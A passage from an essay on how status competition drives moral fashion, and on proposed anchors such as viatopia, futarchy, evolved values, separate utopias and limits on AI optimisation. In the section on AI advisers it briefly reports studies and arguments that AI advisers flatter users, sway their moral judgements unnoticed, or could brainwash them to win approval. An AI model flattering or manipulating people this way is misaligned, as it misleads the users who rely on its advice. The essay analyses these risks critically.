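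Dai thought "convergence" was too strong a word. One of his priorities is getting people to base their moral views on careful philosophy rather than status games, and liberals have no such programme. He also wanted an explicit principle for when to adjust the rules. For example, economic growth usually adds to people's options, but it might remove them all if it hastened the arrival of a dangerous AI. Ngo accepted that many familiar rules fail when extinction is at stake, but he thought fewer do than people believe.

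Liberal rules have at least been tried. Hu Shi and Lu Xun could attack the cult of chastity because a magazine was free to print them, and British campaigners could petition Parliament against the slave trade. The same freedoms let people compete in outrage on social media, so liberal rules do more to protect the means of correcting an escalation than to prevent one. Dai's principle would allow more flexibility, but people allowed to set a rule aside for the sake of the long-term future could also do so to look far-sighted.

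### Viatopia and candour about status

MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of a broader idea he calls viatopia, a halfway stage from which a society is well placed to reach a future close to the best possible, even if nobody yet knows what that would be. He compares aiming for it to lost travellers climbing to higher ground, which makes sense even if they don't yet know where they should go. The essay, which also appeared as Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), contrasts this with aiming at a fixed utopia and with solving urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill thinks every generation's utopias have looked appalling to its descendants, and that solving problems one at a time gives people no way to decide which to put first if advanced AI brings many at once.

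In a footnote, he defines a viatopia more exactly as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed "best feasible" outcome, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. If a society's future would otherwise be worth nothing, it would need at least a 50 per cent chance of such an outcome to qualify.

MacAskill's provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes wealth, scientific knowledge, peace and a very low risk of catastrophe. It also includes people who are able and willing to reflect on their values, and debates arranged so that better arguments win over time. These last two would limit status-driven drift most directly, but Dai criticized both. He wrote that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, and that the vast majority seem to lack both the mental capacity and the philosophical tradition to reflect on their values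 productively. Another reader asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. MacAskill's comparison with higher ground seems a fair answer for wealth and peace. It works less well for debate, because members of a zealous parish would say that the better arguments had already won.

Dai added that, because admitting to a status motive lowers a person's status, the people designing the debates would tend to leave the problem out. Elsewhere he suggested two ways around this. A movement could keep some distance from the people who study its status games, so that their candour would not embarrass it. Or a society might come to admire explicit reasoning about status. The second would reward candour, but people could then compete in candour, confessing to small vanities to appear free of large ones.

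A secret ballot is less demanding. The conformists at Willer's wine tasting were kinder to the dissenter in private, and members of an assembly might also be franker in private. They could vote secretly on a moral question before and after their public debate, and publish both totals. A large gap between what members said and how they voted would show that many had reservations. But the public would be less able to hold individual members to account, and the ballot would not detect an escalation that everyone sincerely believed in.

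### Scores, betting markets and cultural variety

Hanson thinks moral fashion flourishes where people cannot agree on how to weigh competing considerations. Firms avoid this problem when they calculate profit, because accountants subtract total cost from total revenue, counting every dollar equally. If each firm could choose its own weights for rent or wages, they might well change with fashion. On Overcoming Bias, he suggests that people agree on an equally precise way to score a culture's whole package of morals, norms and status markers. A campaigner for a new norm would then have to show that it raised the score.

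Such a score would be an anchor, but Hanson himself calls agreement on one "a huge ask". Moral disagreements are largely about the weights, so people would have to resolve most of them before they could agree on the score meant to resolve them. Ambitious campaigners would also try to influence the formula.

Hanson's other suggestion is futarchy, a form of government in which people choose a goal and use betting markets to choose the policies. Suppose the goal is to reach the stars, and a government is considering a new law. In one market, traders buy and sell a ticket that pays $1 if humanity reaches the goal, and the organisers refund every trade if the law fails. In a second market, traders buy and sell the same kind of ticket, but the organisers refund every trade if the law passes. If the first ticket trades at 34 cents and the second at 30, the traders expect the law to help, and the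 government adopts it. Hanson thinks traders would see the collapse of civilisation as an obstacle to reaching the stars, and would therefore favour policies that limit moral drift.

Traders make money by being right, regardless of what their friends admire, much as the vaccine teams got credit only if the vaccine worked. But traders would have to wait a long time for the money, and someone who can earn 3 per cent a year elsewhere should pay only about 5 cents today for a certain dollar in a hundred years. The organisers could invest the stakes to make up for this. Most traders would still sell long before the result was known, so they would have to guess what later traders would believe, which is uncomfortably close to guessing what will be in fashion.

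The goal itself may be a worse problem. A cruel civilisation can still reach the stars, and if traders thought forced labour would build the ships sooner, the market would favour it. To work as an anchor, the goal would also have to stay fixed for centuries, which is a kind of lock-in. Hanson doubts whether people would feel committed enough to such a goal to endure the hardships of pursuing it.

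In a later post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson considers two social remedies. People could shame those who campaign to change a culture's morals, which would take away the status that activists now gain. They could also tolerate much deeper differences between cultures, so that no single fashion could spread to everyone. He points out that Europeans came to tolerate religious differences after their religious conflicts became ruinous. But he sees almost no desire for similar tolerance between today's cultural factions, partly because people enjoy asserting their status by condemning others.

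Both remedies would have protected some of the worst customs in this history. A norm against activism would have shamed Thomas Clarkson and the founders of the anti-foot-binding societies along with the men who promoted widow suicide. Tolerance between cultures would not help a girl whose own culture binds her feet. A right to leave would help adults, but the girl's bones would be broken before she was old enough to use it.

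### Evolved values as an anchor

*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, an essay on LessWrong, proposes defining human values, for AI systems that try to learn them, as the preferences that people evolved to have as social animals. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) instead uses people's idealised wishes. The essay would leave AI systems and scientists to discover what the evolved preferences are.

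The definition covers only what nearly everyone shares. Almost everyone wants humanity to survive, has some sense of fairness, and likes parks and seashores. The definition leaves open the questions on which societies differ, such as how to balance freedom against social cohesion. Evolved values give a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of outcomes but not others. Evolved sympathy might rank two hours of company for a sick person above none, yet fail to rank eight hours against eleven. An AI that relied on evolved values would have no reason to insist on the hours that competition had added.

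One reader objected that evolved values conflict with one another and include ambition, tribal loyalty and a taste for dominance. The reader added that concern for all of humanity is a late and strange development. The essay's author answered that the definition includes only what people generally agree on. But the desire for status is very widely shared, so an AI that faithfully served evolved values would serve that desire too.

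The essay's approach to desires that evolved under different conditions might help here. People evolved to like sugar and fat when both were scarce, and now those cravings make them ill. An AI might respect the craving, respect what people would crave if they had evolved in the modern world, or invent a better medicine. For such cases the essay returns to something like CEV, in which the AI asks what people would want if they knew more and "also were more evolved", though perhaps only by a limited amount. The wish for approval may be a similar case, since it evolved in small bands and now responds to audiences of millions. But asking what people would want on reflection brings back all the problems that status causes for idealisation.

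The proposal also depends on evolutionary psychology, an immature science. By the essay's own account, many of the field's claims are plausible stories that are hard to test, and AI would need huge advances in the field before it could use the definition in full. Yet the definition already settles one disputed moral question by giving AI systems no moral weight of their own, on the ground that people built them and evolution did not. If that is a mistake, an AI that took the definition as final would have no way to find out.

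### Separate worlds

Kosoy would deal with moral disagreement by bargaining. Her lower limit on how good the future could be is a world where an AI builds each person a private utopia, as isolated from the others as that person wishes. People who agree could share one. She wants the bargain to be acceptable to the vast majority, and good enough that nobody would start a war or a race to build AI in the hope of something better.

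This would prevent the results of one status competition from becoming rules for everyone, including the people who lost it. A parishioner who believed in eleven hours could live among people who agreed with her, and her former neighbours could stop at two.

Dai could not see how very isolated utopias would work, because people spend much of their lives competing for status and a person living alone has nobody to admire him. He also asked what would stop somebody from simulating his enemies to punish them, or a crowd of low-status people to lord it over. Kosoy answered that the AI could create other people to live in each utopia. Her rules would forbid copying an existing person without consent but would allow the crowd. She agreed that this could be bad but still preferred it to human extinction.

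If the created people can suffer, they are like the widows of Changshu, who suffered for honours that other people enjoyed. They would also have no say in the bargain, because they would not exist until after it was made. A rule giving them the right to leave, or forbidding their creation for such purposes, would protect them, but it would also impose the bargainers' morality on every private world.

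Dai also objected that the plan might waste too much value. He put Kosoy's lower limit roughly midway, on a logarithmic scale, between the best possible future and one in which an AI has killed everyone. If extinction is worth 1 unit and the best future a trillion, the midpoint is a million, or one millionth of the best. Someone who wants as much total well-being as possible would find this almost as disappointing as extinction. Kosoy replied that hardly anyone has that goal, and perhaps nobody sincerely does. Dai said that he was not a utilitarian either, but that he might turn out to be one after long reflection and did not want to close off that possibility.

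In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick proposed a less extreme separation, in which communities pursue their own ideals and anyone may leave. MacAskill mentions this as a possible form of viatopia and has suggested that the best societies might win out if people could choose freely among them. But free movement can also make a community more extreme, because its moderates may leave first.

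### Limits on optimisation

Vladimir Nesov, another contributor to LessWrong, responded to Dai's essay on morality by proposing that a powerful AI improve the world only within the range of situations where relatively well-understood values apply, and prevent strange or controversial situations outside it. He considers avoiding human extinction one of the few aims understood well enough to pursue now. The range could widen as people learn more about their values.

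Nesov's reason is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it was meant to measure once people try hard to improve it. Suppose patients say they feel better with up to three hours of company a week, and nobody has ever tried more than four. An AI told to improve their welfare could reasonably arrange three hours for everyone. If it concluded from the same figures that forty would be better still, it would be extending a pattern far beyond the observed cases. Under Nesov's rule, it would stop near four and wait for people to find out more.

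Restraint limits the effects of an escalated value, even if nobody has noticed the escalation. Nesov accepts that it may leave most of the universe's resources unused for a very long time. Restraint would be hard to maintain if a rival were building an AI without the same limits. People also have to decide which values they understand well, and they may mistake familiarity for understanding. Parishioners who have visited for eleven hours all their lives would count that number as well understood, and might consider a return to two hours strange and controversial.

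### AI advisers in a moral competition

In the same discussion, Dai asked what would happen when everyone used AI advisers to play status games, including the game of moral philosophy. One likely effect follows from Spence's account of signalling. A thoughtful moral essay used to be some evidence of care, because a careless person would have found it tedious to write. If an AI will write one for anybody in a minute, readers can no longer use the essay to tell who is careful. People who want to show their devotion might then compete by making sacrifices that an AI cannot make for them, such as giving up money or breaking with friends.

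AI advisers could also restrain a competition for status. When Cal suggests criminal charges against the senator, any listener with a phone could ask an adviser and learn that the senator has broken no law. An adviser might tell a nervous parishioner, in private, that surveys show most of her neighbours also think three hours is too many. Whether people would get this help depends on what they ask for and what companies train the systems to do.

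In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) report that ChatGPT argued on different occasions both for and against sacrificing one person to save five. They showed one of these arguments to each of 767 Americans, then asked them about a version of the trolley problem. Participants' answers moved towards the argument they had read, even when they knew a chatbot had written it, yet about 80 per cent said the argument had not influenced them. People are unlikely to correct for an influence they do not notice.

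People may also have some reason to trust the advice. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Dillion, Mondal and colleagues compared answers from OpenAI's model GPT-4o with those in *The Ethicist*, the *New York Times* advice column that Appiah writes. Americans rated the model's answers as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful. But the ratings measure only how good the advice seems, and a model trained to please its readers could score well by impressing them, as a skilled grandstander does.

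In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) studied the content of the models' advice. They gave 22 dilemmas to several models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. When a dilemma set a moral rule against the greater good, the models had a stronger preference than people for doing nothing. In a follow-up with 474 people, most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could reverse when the researchers reworded the question. The biases probably came from the extra training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

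Philosophers' judgements also change with the wording of a question, but their errors are partly independent. Millions of people who consult the same few models may all err in the same direction, and their agreement would then be poor evidence, like that of the nine people who copied the first speaker. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this convergence could reinforce itself, because models learn opinions from people and repeat them to users, whose writing then helps train the next models. The researchers simulated this loop and also found sudden, lasting drops in diversity in records of real conversations with GPT models after new versions came out. These drops fit the hypothesis, but a new version may also attract different users or uses, and a narrower range of conversations does not prove that people's moral beliefs have become more alike.

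All four studies used models that companies have since replaced, and none followed people's values for years. Dai expects AI to remain weak at philosophy, because developers train AI most easily where they can check answers quickly and cheaply, as in mathematics or programming, and they can't do that in philosophy. AI might therefore become better at producing persuasive moral arguments than sound ones. The number of arguments could also be a problem. If one argument attracts three replies, and each reply attracts three more, the tenth round contains 59,049 replies. No one could read them all, so people would have to trust a machine to judge which ones mattered.

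Byrnes (2026), in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, suggests building an AI adviser that cares more about the truth than about being liked. He observes that an AI seeking people's immediate approval will flatter them, while one seeking their eventual approval has a reason to brainwash them. His preferred AI would resemble a "disagreeable nerd" who reads everything, thinks about how humanity should handle advanced AI, and reports its conclusions even if they are unwelcome. He says he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but likes the alternatives less.

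Dai asked how such an AI would choose what to be interested in, since he suspects that human nerds choose partly by unconsciously calculating status. Byrnes replied that it could care about the long-term future as well as enjoy working things out. He also pointed out that people sometimes stand by a principle when they expect everyone to scorn them for it, which is hard to explain as a bid for future status. Even if Byrnes is right about the AI's motives, the people who hear its advice would still be influenced by status, and they could ignore the advice or even admire one another for ignoring it.

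### The choice between drift and lock-in

Byrnes describes what he calls the value drift dilemma. If developers do not lock in some of an AI's values, such as the belief that torture is bad, nobody can predict what it will value after technology and its own understanding have changed radically. If they do, they rule out moral growth, and the AI may break when the world no longer fits the terms used to define those values. Freezing technology would not be enough to prevent this, because hard thinking about philosophy can also change what a value seems to mean.

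Byrnes finds both options intuitively unacceptable, and says he used to keep rejecting each in turn. He now thinks the dilemma is a fact of life that people would face even without advanced AI. If he has to choose, he leans towards leaving values open, as human societies mostly do, and trusting the AI to use foresight to protect what matters to it. One of his readers suggested that, before changing itself, the AI could predict where the whole series of changes would lead and refuse to start if the end was torture. This would help the AI avoid losing a value by accident, but if it had learned an escalated value, it would protect that value too.

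How long a society should reflect before settling anything depends on how fast it learns and how likely it is to go wrong in the meantime. As an invented example, suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that its present values are good enough to settle on. Each decade of honest reflection removes a tenth of the remaining chance of error, but also carries a 2 per cent risk that some movement will take over and lock in bad values. The table shows the chance that the society ends up with good values.

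| Years of reflection | 0 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society learns, 2% risk per decade | 60% | 69% | 70% | 64% | 44% |
| Society learns, 0.5% risk per decade | 60% | 74% | 82% | 86% | 81% |
| Society learns nothing, 2% risk per decade | 60% | 54% | 49% | 40% | 27% |

In the first row, the society does best by reflecting for about a century. Reducing the risk of a takeover makes a longer reflection worthwhile and improves the result considerably, which is a reason to work on the safeguards before the reflection begins. Someone who thinks that all moral reflection is a status game should expect the result in the last row. This gives her a reason to lock in her present values at once, although by her own account they came from the same kind of game.

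Societies can also entrench the way people debate while leaving their conclusions open. MacAskill wants the structures of a viatopia to do this, and to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. The distinction between procedures and conclusions is useful, but the two can't be fully separated. A rule that everyone may speak and vote already depends on the moral view that everyone counts. In Ming China, such a rule would have given widows a say in whether they could remarry.

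Another possibility is to fix a value for a limited time. The American constitution of 1787 forbade Congress to ban the import of slaves before 1808, and barred amendments to that clause until then. Congress banned the trade from the first day it could. West Germany's constitution of 1949 permanently protects human dignity from amendment, and its drafters had seen how far a country's values could move in a few years. An expiry date limited the harm that the American clause did, but with one in the German clause, every extremist party would have known how long it had to wait.
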